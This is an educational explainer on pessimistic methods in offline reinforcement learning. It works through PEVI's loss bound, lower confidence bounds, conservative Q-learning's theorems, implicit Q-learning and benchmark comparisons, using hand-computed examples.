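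Other recent methods keep the stopping rule and drop the punishment. Kim and Sreenath's method stops a simulated episode when it leaves the region that the recorded data support, and discards the step that left it. The last accepted state keeps its estimated value, as if the episode had been interrupted. This rule does not penalize the unfamiliar step, so their pessimism comes from a separate term that keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. With 100 recorded episodes, the method raised the HalfCheetah score from about 67 to 88, compared with 93 for the same learner trained on all 1,000 episodes without simulated data. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar rule during model training, ending each practice prediction once the model's uncertainty passes a threshold.

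Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use neither a penalty nor a halt state. They end simulated episodes at an uncertainty threshold and let them run for 64 to 512 steps, where most methods allow only a few. Long episodes partly replace the penalty, because overestimated values enter training through the estimate at the end of an episode, and discounting shrinks that estimate. At γ = 0.99, an estimate five steps away keeps 95 per cent of its weight, and one 256 steps away keeps about 8 per cent. Across 33 datasets, their algorithm performed about as well as the leading pessimistic ones and set new best scores on seven. The policy it trains also uses what has happened since deployment, so it can try an unfamiliar action and drop it if the result is bad. A halt state gives a planner no incentive to do this.

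## How do lower confidence bounds work?

MOReL and MOPO build pessimism into a learned model and then plan in it. A lower confidence bound builds pessimism into the value estimates. In the two-drug example, this took one subtraction per drug because treatment ended after a single choice. When one decision follows another, the value of an action today depends on estimates of later values, which can also be wrong. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) introduced pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which carries the subtraction back through a sequence of decisions, and showed what this guarantees.

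### One pass, from the last step to the first

PEVI handles problems with a fixed number of steps, H, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and no discounting. V̂ₕ(s) is the estimated value of being in state s at step h, counting all rewards from that step to the end. There are no rewards after step H, so PEVI sets the value at step H + 1 to zero. It then works backwards from step H to step 1 and does five things at each step.

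1. It estimates the Bellman backup of every state-action pair, meaning the immediate reward plus the expected value V̂ₕ₊₁ of the next state. Call the estimate B̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁(s, a). In a problem small enough for a table, this is the average of r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) over the recorded visits to the pair.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a), which is larger where the record says less about the pair.
3. It truncates the result, raising anything below 0 to 0 and lowering anything above H − h + 1 to that number. Only H − h + 1 rewards remain, so no true value lies outside this range. The result is the pessimistic Q-value, Q̂ₕ(s, a).
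4. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest Q̂ₕ.
5. It sets V̂ₕ(s) to the value of that action and moves one step back, where V̂ₕ goes into the next round of backups.

PEVI's pessimism comes entirely from the penalty in line 2, and the choice of action in line 4 adds no further caution. Jin and colleagues took the form of this penalty from the bonus that exploring agents add to their value estimates, and reversed its sign.

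### A busy path and a quiet one

Suppose an agent makes two moves and gets a reward only after the second. Its first move commits it to one of two paths. The dataset contains 400 samples of each step on the busy path and four of each step on the quiet one. The average final reward is 0.6 on the busy path and 0.9 on the quiet one. Let the penalty be 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

| | Busy path | Quiet path |
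|---|---|---|
| Samples at each step | 400 | 4 |
| Estimated final reward | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Penalty at each step | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic value at the second step | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Pessimistic value at the first step | 0.50 | −0.10, truncated to 0 |

A planner without a penalty takes the quiet path, while PEVI takes the busy one. If the agent adds 1/√n at each step instead of subtracting it, the busy path is worth 0.70 and the quiet path 1.50 (truncation limits the quiet path's value at the second step to 1). An exploring agent would therefore take the quiet path and collect the samples missing from the record.

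Penalties accumulate along a path because each backup starts from a value that already includes the later penalties. Suppose the quiet path's first move had 400 samples and its second had only four. The path would be worth 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.35, and PEVI would still choose the busy path. It would reject a well-sampled first move because the next move has so few samples. For the same reason, a hospital might avoid a common operation if it often leads to a condition the hospital has rarely treated.

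More data can reverse the choice. If the estimates stay the same and the quiet path has 25 samples at each step, both paths are worth 0.50. With more than 25, PEVI takes the quiet path.

### Where a policy's loss comes from

To say what PEVI guarantees, Jin and colleagues first split the loss of a learned policy π̂, which is the best achievable value minus the value that π̂ really earns. They define the error at a pair as the true backup minus the estimate:

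ιₕ(s, a) = BₕV̂ₕ₊₁(s, a) − Q̂ₕ(s, a)

Bₕ is the true Bellman backup, which the learner cannot compute. ι is positive when the estimate is too low and negative when it is too high.

Now write V* for the optimal value and V^π̂ for the true value of the learned policy, both from the first state. The loss V* − V^π̂ equals (V̂₁ − V^π̂) + (V* − V̂₁). The bracket V̂₁ − V^π̂ is the amount by which the learner overrates its own policy. At each step, part of that gap is the error −ι at the current pair, and the rest passes to the next state, so the whole gap is the sum of −ι along the path of π̂. Unrolling V* − V̂₁ along the path of the optimal policy π* in the same way gives the sum of ι there, plus a term for the different actions that the two policies choose:

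loss = −Σₕ E_π̂[ ιₕ ] + Σₕ E_π*[ ιₕ ] + Σₕ E_π*[ Q̂ₕ(s, π*) − Q̂ₕ(s, π̂) ]

- Spurious correlation, −Σₕ E_π̂[ ιₕ ], is the total overestimate along the learned policy's own path.
- Intrinsic uncertainty, Σₕ E_π*[ ιₕ ], is the total underestimate along the optimal policy's path.
- Optimisation error, the remaining sum, is the estimated value that π̂ gives up by not choosing the action that looks best. It is never positive when π̂ is greedy.

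Spurious correlation is the selection effect that makes the luckiest of ten untried drugs look good. The learner chooses its policy π̂ using estimates from the data, so it tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated. If someone had fixed π̂ before seeing the data, and each estimate were right on average, the errors along its path would average out to zero. The optimal policy does not depend on the data, so its path is not selected for underestimates.

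### How a valid penalty removes the selection effect

Jin and colleagues call Γ an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the random record,

| B̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁(s, a) − BₕV̂ₕ₊₁(s, a) | ≤ Γₕ(s, a) for every pair and every step at once.

If this holds, an estimated backup is at most Γ too high, so subtracting Γ brings it down to the true backup or below. Raising negative results to zero can't push them above the true backup, which is never negative, so ι is at least 0 everywhere. The estimated backup is also at most Γ too low, and the subtraction lowers it by another Γ, so ι is at most 2Γ.

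Since ι is never negative, spurious correlation can't add to the loss. Optimisation error can't either. Only intrinsic uncertainty remains, which gives Theorem 4.2 of Jin and colleagues:

loss ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

The bound is twice the sum of the penalties along the path the optimal policy would take, and penalties on other paths do not affect it. The same derivation works for any other policy in place of π*, so PEVI also does nearly as well as any policy whose path the data covers well, including the behaviour policy.

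The example used a penalty of 1/√n to keep the arithmetic easy, but Hoeffding's inequality allows an estimate to be off by more than that up to 27 per cent of the time. For all four estimates in the example to stay within their penalties at once with probability 95 per cent, the inequality requires a penalty of about 1.59/√n. With that penalty, the busy path is worth 0.44 and the quiet path is still worth 0. If the busy path is the better one, the theorem limits the loss to 0.32. If the quiet path is better, the limit is 3.2, which is uninformative because no reward exceeds 1.

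Suppose we add 999 more quiet paths, each with four samples per step, and every quiet path pays 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The chance that at least one of them paid out all four times is 99.97 per cent, so an unpenalised planner will almost certainly choose a path with a perfect average. PEVI has to widen its penalty to cover 2,002 estimates instead of four, but the number of estimates enters only through a logarithm, so the factor rises from 1.59 to 2.38. A perfect average from four samples is then worth 0 and the busy path is worth 0.36, so PEVI takes the busy path. The bound on the loss rises from 0.32 to 0.48.

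Kevin Jamieson's University of Washington lecture *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this bound with one for a planner that estimates the transition probabilities and then plans without a penalty. The unpenalised planner's bound contains the same sum along the optimal path, plus a sum of the same form along the path of the planner's own policy. This second sum can be arbitrarily large, because nothing stops the planner from choosing a policy that visits regions with few samples. The benefit of pessimism is that, when the penalty is valid, V̂₁ ≤ V^π̂ ≤ V*, so the learned policy earns at least what the algorithm estimated. Jamieson stresses that pessimism does not make the transitions any easier to estimate.

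The intrinsic uncertainty remains, and no algorithm can remove it in general. Jin and colleagues prove this with a family of problems in which the first action leads, with some unknown probability, to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The algorithm must pick the better of two first actions from a limited number of samples. For any algorithm, there is a problem in this family and a dataset for which the loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the optimal path. PEVI's worst-case loss is therefore close to the best possible, though other algorithms can match this, and the size of that loss depends on what the data cover.

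### The penalty in a linear model

A table of counts works only if the agent meets the same states again and again. Jin and colleagues also work out the penalty for problems where each pair has a known list of d numbers, its feature vector φ(s, a), and where the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. PEVI then estimates the backup by regression on the features. For each step it adds up the recorded pairs in a matrix,

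Λₕ = Σ φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the pairs recorded at step h, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant, set to 1. The penalty is

Γₕ(s, a) = β · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

The penalty for a state-action pair (s, a) is smaller when the dataset contains more pairs whose features point in the same direction as those of (s, a).

If each state-action pair has its own feature, so that φ is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, then Λₕ is diagonal, and each entry is a pair's count n plus λ. With λ = 1, the penalty is β/√(n + 1), which is the example's 1/√n scaled by β, with 1 added to the count.

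When actions share features, an action missing from the data can still count as familiar. Suppose a low dose of a drug has features (1, 0), a high dose (0, 1), and a middle dose (0.5, 0.5). The record contains 100 patients on each of the outer doses and none on the middle one. Leaving out β, the penalty is 0.100 for either outer dose and 0.070 for the middle dose, so the untried dose gets the smallest penalty. That is correct if the model is right, because the middle dose then behaves as an even mixture of the other two, and all 200 patients provide evidence about it. If the drug becomes toxic only in the middle range, the penalty is much too small. With a separate feature for each dose, the middle dose's penalty would be 1.

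Jin and colleagues also interpret the square root in Bayesian terms. When it is small, it is about √2 times the square root of the information gain, which measures how much one more observation of the pair would reduce uncertainty about the model's coefficients. PEVI avoids pairs with a high information gain, which an exploring agent would seek out.

For the penalty to be valid, the scale β has to be about d · H times the square root of a logarithm. β is this large partly because PEVI uses the same record to compute V̂ₕ₊₁ and to estimate its backup, so a lucky set of patients can inflate both. The proof therefore has to cover every value function that the algorithm might have produced. Using a separate slice of the record for each step removes the dependence between V̂ₕ₊₁ and the data used to estimate its backup, which reduces β to about √d · H. But each estimate then has only 1/H of the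 data, which makes it less precise by a factor of √H, so slicing helps mainly when there are more features than steps.

Hoeffding penalties have a different weakness, which is that they ignore how much values vary within their possible range. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes them as overly pessimistic and replaces the range with the estimated variance of the reward and next value. With 20 steps and 100 samples, a range-based penalty is about 20/√100 = 2, ignoring logarithms. If the next value has a standard deviation of only 1, a variance-based penalty is about 0.1. Unlike MOPO's penalty, which uses predicted noise, this one divides the variance by the number of samples, so a treatment with variable outcomes gets a small penalty if the data contain many samples of it.

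### Problems with no last step

A discounted problem has no final step from which to work backwards. Rashidinejad and colleagues adapted the method to this case under the name VI-LCB, for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. It starts with a value of 0 everywhere and repeats the pessimistic backup

Q(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for T = log N/(1 − γ) rounds, where N is the number of samples and r̂ and P̂ are the averages in the record. Each round uses a fresh slice of the data, for the same reason as in PEVI. A round changes a state's value and policy only if the new value is higher than the old one. If every penalty is valid, the values rise from round to round and never exceed what the current policy would really earn. Compared with any other policy, the loss is at most γᵀ/(1 − γ) plus twice the discounted penalties along that policy's path. The γᵀ/(1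 − γ) is the cost of stopping after T rounds, and it is at most 1/(N(1 − γ)).

The proof needs a large penalty:

b(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · √( L/m ), with L = 2000 · log( 2(T + 1)S|A|/δ )

Here m is the number of samples of the pair in the current slice, S is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. With a million samples, 100 states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and δ equal to one in a million, VI-LCB runs about 1,382 rounds, each using a slice of 723 samples. Even if one pair filled a whole slice, its penalty would be about 890, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 100. Every update would be negative, so VI-LCB would keep its starting policy, which picks the most common action in the first slice. Rashidinejad and colleagues say that practical versions do not need the slicing. A practical version would also need a far smaller constant, which the proof would not cover.

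### Pessimistic Q-learning

PEVI and VI-LCB in their tabular forms estimate transition probabilities, which takes a lot of memory when there are many states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the penalty into Q-learning, which needs no such model. Their algorithm, LCB-Q, reads the record once, one step at a time. When it reads a step (s, a, r, s′) taken at time h, and this is the nth time it has met that pair at that time, it updates

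Qₕ(s, a) ← (1 − ηₙ) · Qₕ(s, a) + ηₙ · ( r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) − bₙ )

with ηₙ = (H + 1)/(H + n) and bₙ proportional to √(H³/n), apart from a logarithm.

The learning rate ηₙ matters because the earliest updates are the least reliable, since they use large penalties and values of later states that the algorithm has barely begun to learn. At the first visit ηₙ is 1, so the update replaces the starting value entirely. With ten steps per episode, the last ten of 100 visits carry about two-thirds of the weight. The early penalties therefore count for less and less, and the combined penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

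Shi and colleagues prove the first such guarantee for tabular, model-free Q-learning. Its data requirement matches an earlier bound for VI-LCB but is about H² times the theoretical minimum. A second version removes most of that gap by splitting the next state's value into a reference value, which changes only occasionally, and a small remainder. Averaging the reference over many samples reduces its noise, and the remainder varies little, so their sum is less noisy and needs a smaller penalty.

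### What makes a bound valid, and why neural networks make it hard

Jin and colleagues' proofs allow the actions in the record to be chosen in any way, even based on earlier episodes, so the record could come from an agent that was learning as it went. But the proofs require that, given the recorded state and action, each reward and next state came from the environment's own probabilities. A hospital's record breaks this condition if doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked sicker than their charts show, which makes the drug seem worse than it is. Data from a thousand such patients would shrink the penalty without reducing the bias, so the confidence interval would be narrow and miss the true value.

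The penalty must also hold for all pairs at once, because nobody knows in advance which ones the learner will choose. It can be computed from counts in a table and from Λ in a linear model. For neural networks, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2023) point out in *VIPeR* that earlier algorithms with explicit bounds have to invert a matrix whose size grows with the number of parameters. With a million parameters, a full matrix has a trillion entries and takes up about four terabytes.

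Nguyen-Tang and Arora's own algorithm avoids the matrix. It makes several copies of the record, adds different random noise to the learning targets in each, trains one network per copy, and uses the lowest of the resulting values. Suppose there are ten copies and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. On the busy path, with 400 samples, the noise almost cancels, and the lowest of the ten averages is typically about 0.08 below the original. On the quiet path, with four samples, it is about 0.77 below. Taking the minimum therefore acts as a penalty proportional to 1/√n for n samples, although the algorithm never computes one. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that this gives a valid bound for two-layer networks much wider than the number of samples. Such networks train almost like linear models, so the result does not extend to neural networks in general.

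Most practical methods base the penalty on disagreement within an ensemble, the signal that MOReL uses to detect unknown pairs. In *UNIQ* (2026), for example, the target for Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement about that next state. *UNIQ* describes this as a form of lower confidence bound, but unlike PEVI's penalty, its penalty applies to the next state. If a rare action was recorded only once and happened to lead to a familiar, good state, the ensemble disagrees little about that state, so the target contains almost no penalty for the lack of data on the action.

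An ensemble's penalty can turn into a bonus, depending on where the algorithm applies it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) examined a common design in which all the networks train towards one shared target, the average of their predictions for the next state minus the standard deviation. In a neural network, raising the value of one state-action pair can lower the value of another. Because the shared design subtracts the penalty before training, a penalty at one pair can therefore become a bonus at another. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small random simulations with linear models and discarded those in which the values could diverge. In 221 of the rest, the penalty had become a bonus. This cannot happen if each network trains towards its own predictions and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only at the end, because a standard deviation is never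 negative. An algorithm with this design clearly outperformed earlier methods on a difficult set of maze tasks.

Some neural methods do produce estimates that behave like lower bounds. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses an ensemble of ten learned models and gives most weight to the pessimistic ones. In its experiments, the estimated value stayed close to the policy's true return and consistently below it. In Jin and colleagues' terms, spurious correlation therefore did not add to the loss in those runs. This result doesn't show how much the method undervalued better policies that it passed over.

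## How does conservative Q-learning lower its estimates?

Lower confidence bounds depend on an uncertainty estimate, which is hard to get right for neural networks. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) doesn't need one. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds two terms to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The first pushes down the Q-values of actions that the current policy favours, and the second pushes up the Q-values of actions in the dataset. The two pushes roughly cancel when the policy favours an action that the dataset contains often, but the downward push is stronger when the dataset hardly contains the favoured action.

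### One update by hand

In each round, CQL looks for the Q-values that minimise

loss(Q) = α · ( E_μ[ Q(s, a) ] − E_β[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ · E_β[ ( Q(s, a) − B̂Q̂ₖ(s, a) )² ]

In every term, the states come from the dataset. E_μ uses actions drawn from μ, a distribution that follows the current policy, and E_β uses the recorded actions. The last term is the usual fit to the Bellman backup, B̂Q̂ₖ, which is computed from the previous round's estimates. The number α sets the strength of the two pushes, and choosing it is a separate problem.

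In a table, each Q-value can move independently of the others. Apart from a factor for how common the state is, the part of the loss that involves one state-action pair is α(μ − π_β)Q + ½π_β(Q − B̂Q̂ₖ)², where π_β is the behaviour policy's probability of the action. Setting the slope, α(μ − π_β) + π_β(Q − B̂Q̂ₖ), to zero gives the new value:

Q̂ₖ₊₁(s, a) = B̂Q̂ₖ(s, a) − α · ( μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 )

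Suppose a state has two actions, the behaviour policy took the first action 90 per cent of the time, μ picks each action half the time, and α is 1.

| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the behaviour policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under μ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change to the Q-value | +0.44 | −4 |

In this example, the common action's estimate rises by 0.44 and the rare action's falls by 4. The average change under μ is 0.5 × 0.44 − 0.5 × 4, or −1.78. Under the behaviour policy it is 0.9 × 0.44 − 0.1 × 4, which is zero apart from rounding. If the backups were 10 for the common action and 12 for the rare one, the new values would be 10.44 and 8, and the agent would now prefer the common action. If the backup for the rare action were 16, its new value would be 12 and the agent would still prefer it.

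The update depends on each action's share of the data, not on its count. In the two-drug example, with 1,000 patients on drug A and one on drug B, an even μ lowers B's value by 499.5, although no reward exceeds 1. A record with a million patients on A and 1,000 on B gives the same reduction, even though 1,000 patients are enough to estimate B's recovery rate well. A lower confidence bound would make B's penalty about 32 times smaller with the second record. CQL therefore has to use a smaller α as data accumulate, or it will penalize rare actions just as heavily even when there is enough data to estimate their values well.

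The formula divides by zero for an action that never appears in the dataset. The loss pushes that action's value down and has no data-fitting term for it to limit the drop. Kumar and colleagues assume in their proofs that every action appears at least once in each recorded state, and they note that a program can also clamp the values to a fixed range. In a neural network, the value estimates for different actions share weights, so fitting the recorded actions limits how far the values of the others can fall.

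### A bound on the policy's value but not on every Q-value

Kumar and colleagues first analyse a version with only the downward push. Its update subtracts α · μ/π_β, which lowers the Q-values of the two actions in the example by 0.56 and 5. With a large enough α, every estimated Q-value in the dataset's states is at or below the true value (their Theorem 3.1). Pessimistic value iteration gives the same kind of guarantee, which is stricter than an agent needs.

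With the upward push added, the common action rises by 0.44, so its Q-value can end up above the truth. The policy's average still falls, by 1.78 instead of 2.78. Theorem 3.2 makes this general. When μ is the policy π itself, then with high probability, for every state in the dataset,

V̂^π(s) ≤ V^π(s) − α · [ (I − γP^π)⁻¹ D_CQL ](s) + [ (I − γP^π)⁻¹ E ](s)

The matrix (I − γP^π)⁻¹ adds up a quantity over all the states that π will visit, with discounting. E is the sampling error, which is proportional to R_max/((1 − γ)√n) in a state with n visits. D_CQL is the average push-down under the policy in one state:

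D_CQL(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ( π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 ) = Σₐ ( π(a|s) − π_β(a|s) )² / π_β(a|s)

The second form shows that D_CQL is never negative and is zero only when the policy matches the behaviour policy. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) points out that D_CQL is the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. In the example it is 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1 = 1.78. If the agent stayed in that state forever, with γ = 0.9, CQL would underestimate the policy's value by 17.8 in total.

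If there is no sampling error, any positive α makes V̂^π a lower bound on the true value. Otherwise, α has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the error. The required α shrinks as the data grow and rises as D_CQL falls. Where a policy copies the behaviour policy, CQL subtracts nothing on average, so a lucky sample can still leave the value estimate too high. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the upward push must use the behaviour policy's distribution to guarantee a lower bound.

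Theorem 3.4 concerns the choice between actions. Let Qₖ be the values that ordinary backups with the true dynamics would produce. For a large enough α,

E_β[ Q̂ₖ ] − E_μ[ Q̂ₖ ] > E_β[ Qₖ ] − E_μ[ Qₖ ]

Kumar and colleagues call the update "gap-expanding" because it widens the difference in estimated value between recorded actions and the actions that μ favours, by 1.78 in the example. It therefore takes a larger overestimate for the agent to choose an unfamiliar action.

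Theorem 3.5 describes the policy that comes out at the end. Let M̂ be the MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are the frequencies in the dataset, and d the distribution of states that π visits in it. Then the policy with the highest CQL value is the one that maximises

J(π, M̂) − α/(1 − γ) · E_{s∼d}[ D_CQL(s) ]

CQL maximizes the return in the recorded world, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. The penalty does not depend on the rewards, which matters when the rewards are wrong. Suppose the agent makes one decision, and the behaviour policy takes the rare action with probability 0.1. In the data, the common action has a value of 10 and the rare one 12. A policy that takes the rare action with probability p then scores 10 + 2p − α(p − 0.1)²/0.09, where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, the best p is 0.19, slightly above the behaviour policy's 0.1.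 With α = 0.1, the best p is 1.

A final theorem guarantees that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy in the real environment, to within a margin that shrinks as each state appears more often in the data.

### From the theorems to a program

In theory μ should match the policy under evaluation, but evaluating each policy fully before improving it would take too long. Kumar and colleagues instead let μ be the distribution that makes the downward push largest, with a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The solution is μ proportional to exp(Q), and the loss becomes

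α · E_s[ log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) ) − E_β[ Q(s, a) ] ] + the same fit to the backup

The logarithm acts as a soft maximum. For Q-values of 10 and 12 it is 12.13, and μ puts 88 per cent of its weight on the action valued at 12. CQL therefore mainly lowers the estimate for whichever action currently has the highest Q-value, where an overestimate would do the most harm. A variant, CQL(ρ), also weights the actions by the previous policy, which is more stable when there are many action dimensions. Adding CQL to a standard algorithm takes about 20 lines of code.

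The soft maximum describes the policy only if the policy keeps up with the Q-values, and another theorem requires the two to stay close, so the program trains the policy with a lower learning rate than the Q-network. The theorems cover only tables, linear models and a restricted class of neural networks, so Kumar and colleagues also tested the lower bound by experiment. On three Hopper datasets, CQL's estimate of its policy's value was below the true return by 43, 11 and 7. The version with only the downward push was too low by 151, 23 and 157. Taking the minimum of several Q-networks, a common defence against overestimation, gave estimates that were too high by about 2,500 to 26 trillion. BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data, was too high by 4 to 1,399. Only the two versions of CQL gave estimates below the true return on all three datasets, although three datasets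 for one simulated robot are a small test.

### What CQL achieved in 2020

The main experiments used the D4RL datasets and averaged each score over four random seeds. They compared conservative Q-learning with BEAR, BRAC (another method that limits departures from the behaviour policy), SAC (an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm), and plain imitation, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards.

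| Dataset | CQL | Best competitor other than imitation | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random and expert data | 110.5 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Walker2d, random and expert data | 91.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert data | 92.5 | 53.0 | 1.3 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert data | 111.0 | 4.0 | 111.9 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 104.8 | 108.2 | 107.0 |
| AntMaze, medium, first dataset | 61.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
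| AntMaze, medium, second dataset | 53.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| AntMaze, large, first dataset | 15.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AntMaze, large, second dataset | 14.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, second dataset | 39.2 | 26.5 | 56.9 |

CQL's advantage over earlier methods was largest on data that mixed several policies. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched the best of them. With mixed data, imitation copies bad behaviour along with good, and methods that must first model the behaviour policy may model it poorly.

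In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and it can learn to do so only by joining pieces of different recorded routes, which imitation cannot do. On three of the four larger mazes, every competitor to CQL scored zero, and BEAR scored 8 on the fourth. The CQL(ρ) variant scored only 2 to 5, so success depended on which form of CQL the researchers used.

Plain imitation matched or slightly beat CQL on Hopper data that were half expert and on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah. It clearly beat both CQL variants on one of the robot-hand tasks. A method that can improve on the recorded behaviour has little to add when most of that behaviour is already good.

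Kumar and colleagues also tested CQL on five Atari games with 1 per cent of the samples a learning agent had collected. It scored 14,012 on Q*bert, against 384 for the better of two competing methods, and 61 on Breakout, against 11. Its lead on Seaquest was small, 779 against 673. With 10 per cent of the data, CQL led on three games but trailed on Seaquest and Asterix. Lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions seems to help most when data are scarce.

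When Zhang and colleagues trained CQL on a million steps of Walker2d or HalfCheetah data, mixing expert data with 50 to 90 per cent random data, its scores fell as the random share grew. The formula for D_CQL suggests one reason. If a policy always takes the same action in a state, its penalty there is 1/π_β − 1. For an expert's action, that penalty is about 1 if the action makes up half of the data for that state, and 9 if it makes up a tenth. The penalty for following the expert therefore grows as the expert's share of the data shrinks, although the expert is just as good. Zhang and colleagues respond by cancelling part of the penalty, up to a fixed tolerance, and by sampling the rarer kinds of data more often during training.

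### States that the dataset lacks

Both pushes apply only to states in the dataset, because values in other states never enter the backup. The learned policy may still reach states outside the dataset after deployment.

CQL gives no bound on its estimates in states missing from the data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dealing with the Unknown* that an offline learner has no rewards or transitions from those states, so it cannot bound its error there once sampling error is taken into account. For example, a patient may have a combination of illnesses that the hospital has never treated. CQL penalises the Q-values of unusual drugs for patients in the record, but its loss doesn't include this patient. The network extrapolates this patient's Q-values, which could be too high for every drug.

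The penalty on actions does give indirect protection, because an agent that keeps to familiar actions will usually stay among familiar states. It does not help once the agent is in an unfamiliar state anyway, because CQL has no preference there for actions that lead back to familiar ground. (Li and colleagues add a third push, which lowers values in unfamiliar states.)

### Restricting the policy, or never asking about unseen actions

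Before CQL, the main alternative was to constrain the policy, which limits the actions the learner may use without directly changing the Q-values. BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed to address extrapolation error, computes its backups only from actions close to those in the data. BEAR keeps the learned policy's distribution similar to the behaviour policy's. TD3+BC, a later and simpler method, adds an imitation term to the policy's training objective.

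Theorem 3.5 makes CQL look much like a policy constraint, since both penalise distance from the behaviour policy, but CQL changes the Q-values themselves. To test whether this matters, Kumar and colleagues compared the highest Q-value among random actions with the Q-value of the recorded action. On expert data for Hopper, BEAR's network assigned a higher Q-value to the best random action than to the recorded one. The gap grew throughout training, and BEAR's returns eventually fell. CQL's network generally assigned the recorded action the higher Q-value, and its returns did not collapse. A constraint can stop the learner from using a bad estimate for some time, but the estimate stays in the network, and policy updates keep favouring the overestimated action.

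Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never asking the network about an action that the dataset lacks. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), estimates the value of a state, V(s), from the recorded actions alone, by minimising

| τ − 1(u < 0) | · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. With a higher τ, actions that are better than V(s) count for more. In a state where 90 per cent of the recorded actions are worth 10 and 10 per cent are worth 12, the estimate is 10.2 with τ = 0.5, 11 with τ = 0.9 and 11.8 with τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best action in the dataset.

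The Q-network then learns to predict the reward plus γV(s′). Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(β(Q − V)), where β is a positive constant, so better actions count for more.

IQL does not penalise actions for having little data, but it does take their frequency into account. In the earlier record, 1,000 patients took drug A and 60 per cent of them recovered, while one patient took drug B and recovered. With τ = 0.9 and β = 10, the settings that Kostrikov and colleagues used for AntMaze, V is 0.604 and the resulting policy gives B to about 5 per cent of patients, whereas the greedy rule would give it to everyone and a lower confidence bound would give it to no one.

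In 2021, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored almost the same on nine datasets for simulated robots, with totals of 692 and 699. IQL scored higher on six AntMaze datasets, with a total of 378 to CQL's 304, and it trained in 20 minutes, compared with 80 for CQL.

### How CQL ranks in 2025 and 2026

CQL is still a standard baseline, but it is no longer among the strongest methods on D4RL. Many recent papers quote scores from *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), a library of offline algorithms that its developers tested over four seeds. ReBRAC performs best there on average. It extends TD3+BC by applying the imitation penalty to the value targets as well as to the policy, and by using deeper networks.

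| Average score | Plain imitation | CQL | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (9 datasets) | 50.4 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 89.7 |
| Simple mazes (3) | 1.1 | 33.7 | 46.2 | 96.8 |
| AntMaze (6) | 17.2 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 78.4 |
| Robot hand (12) | 48.2 | 1.5 | 53.4 | 59.4 |
| All 30 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 61.9 | 76.0 |

Overall, CQL did no better than plain imitation. It did far better in the mazes and on the simulated robots, but it failed almost completely with the robot hand, even on expert demonstrations. Tarasov and colleagues found that the 2020 paper's settings performed worse than claimed on most tasks, and that CQL was "extremely sensitive" to settings and implementation details. For example, CQL needed a Q-network with five hidden layers on AntMaze, but that change made it perform worse on the other tasks.

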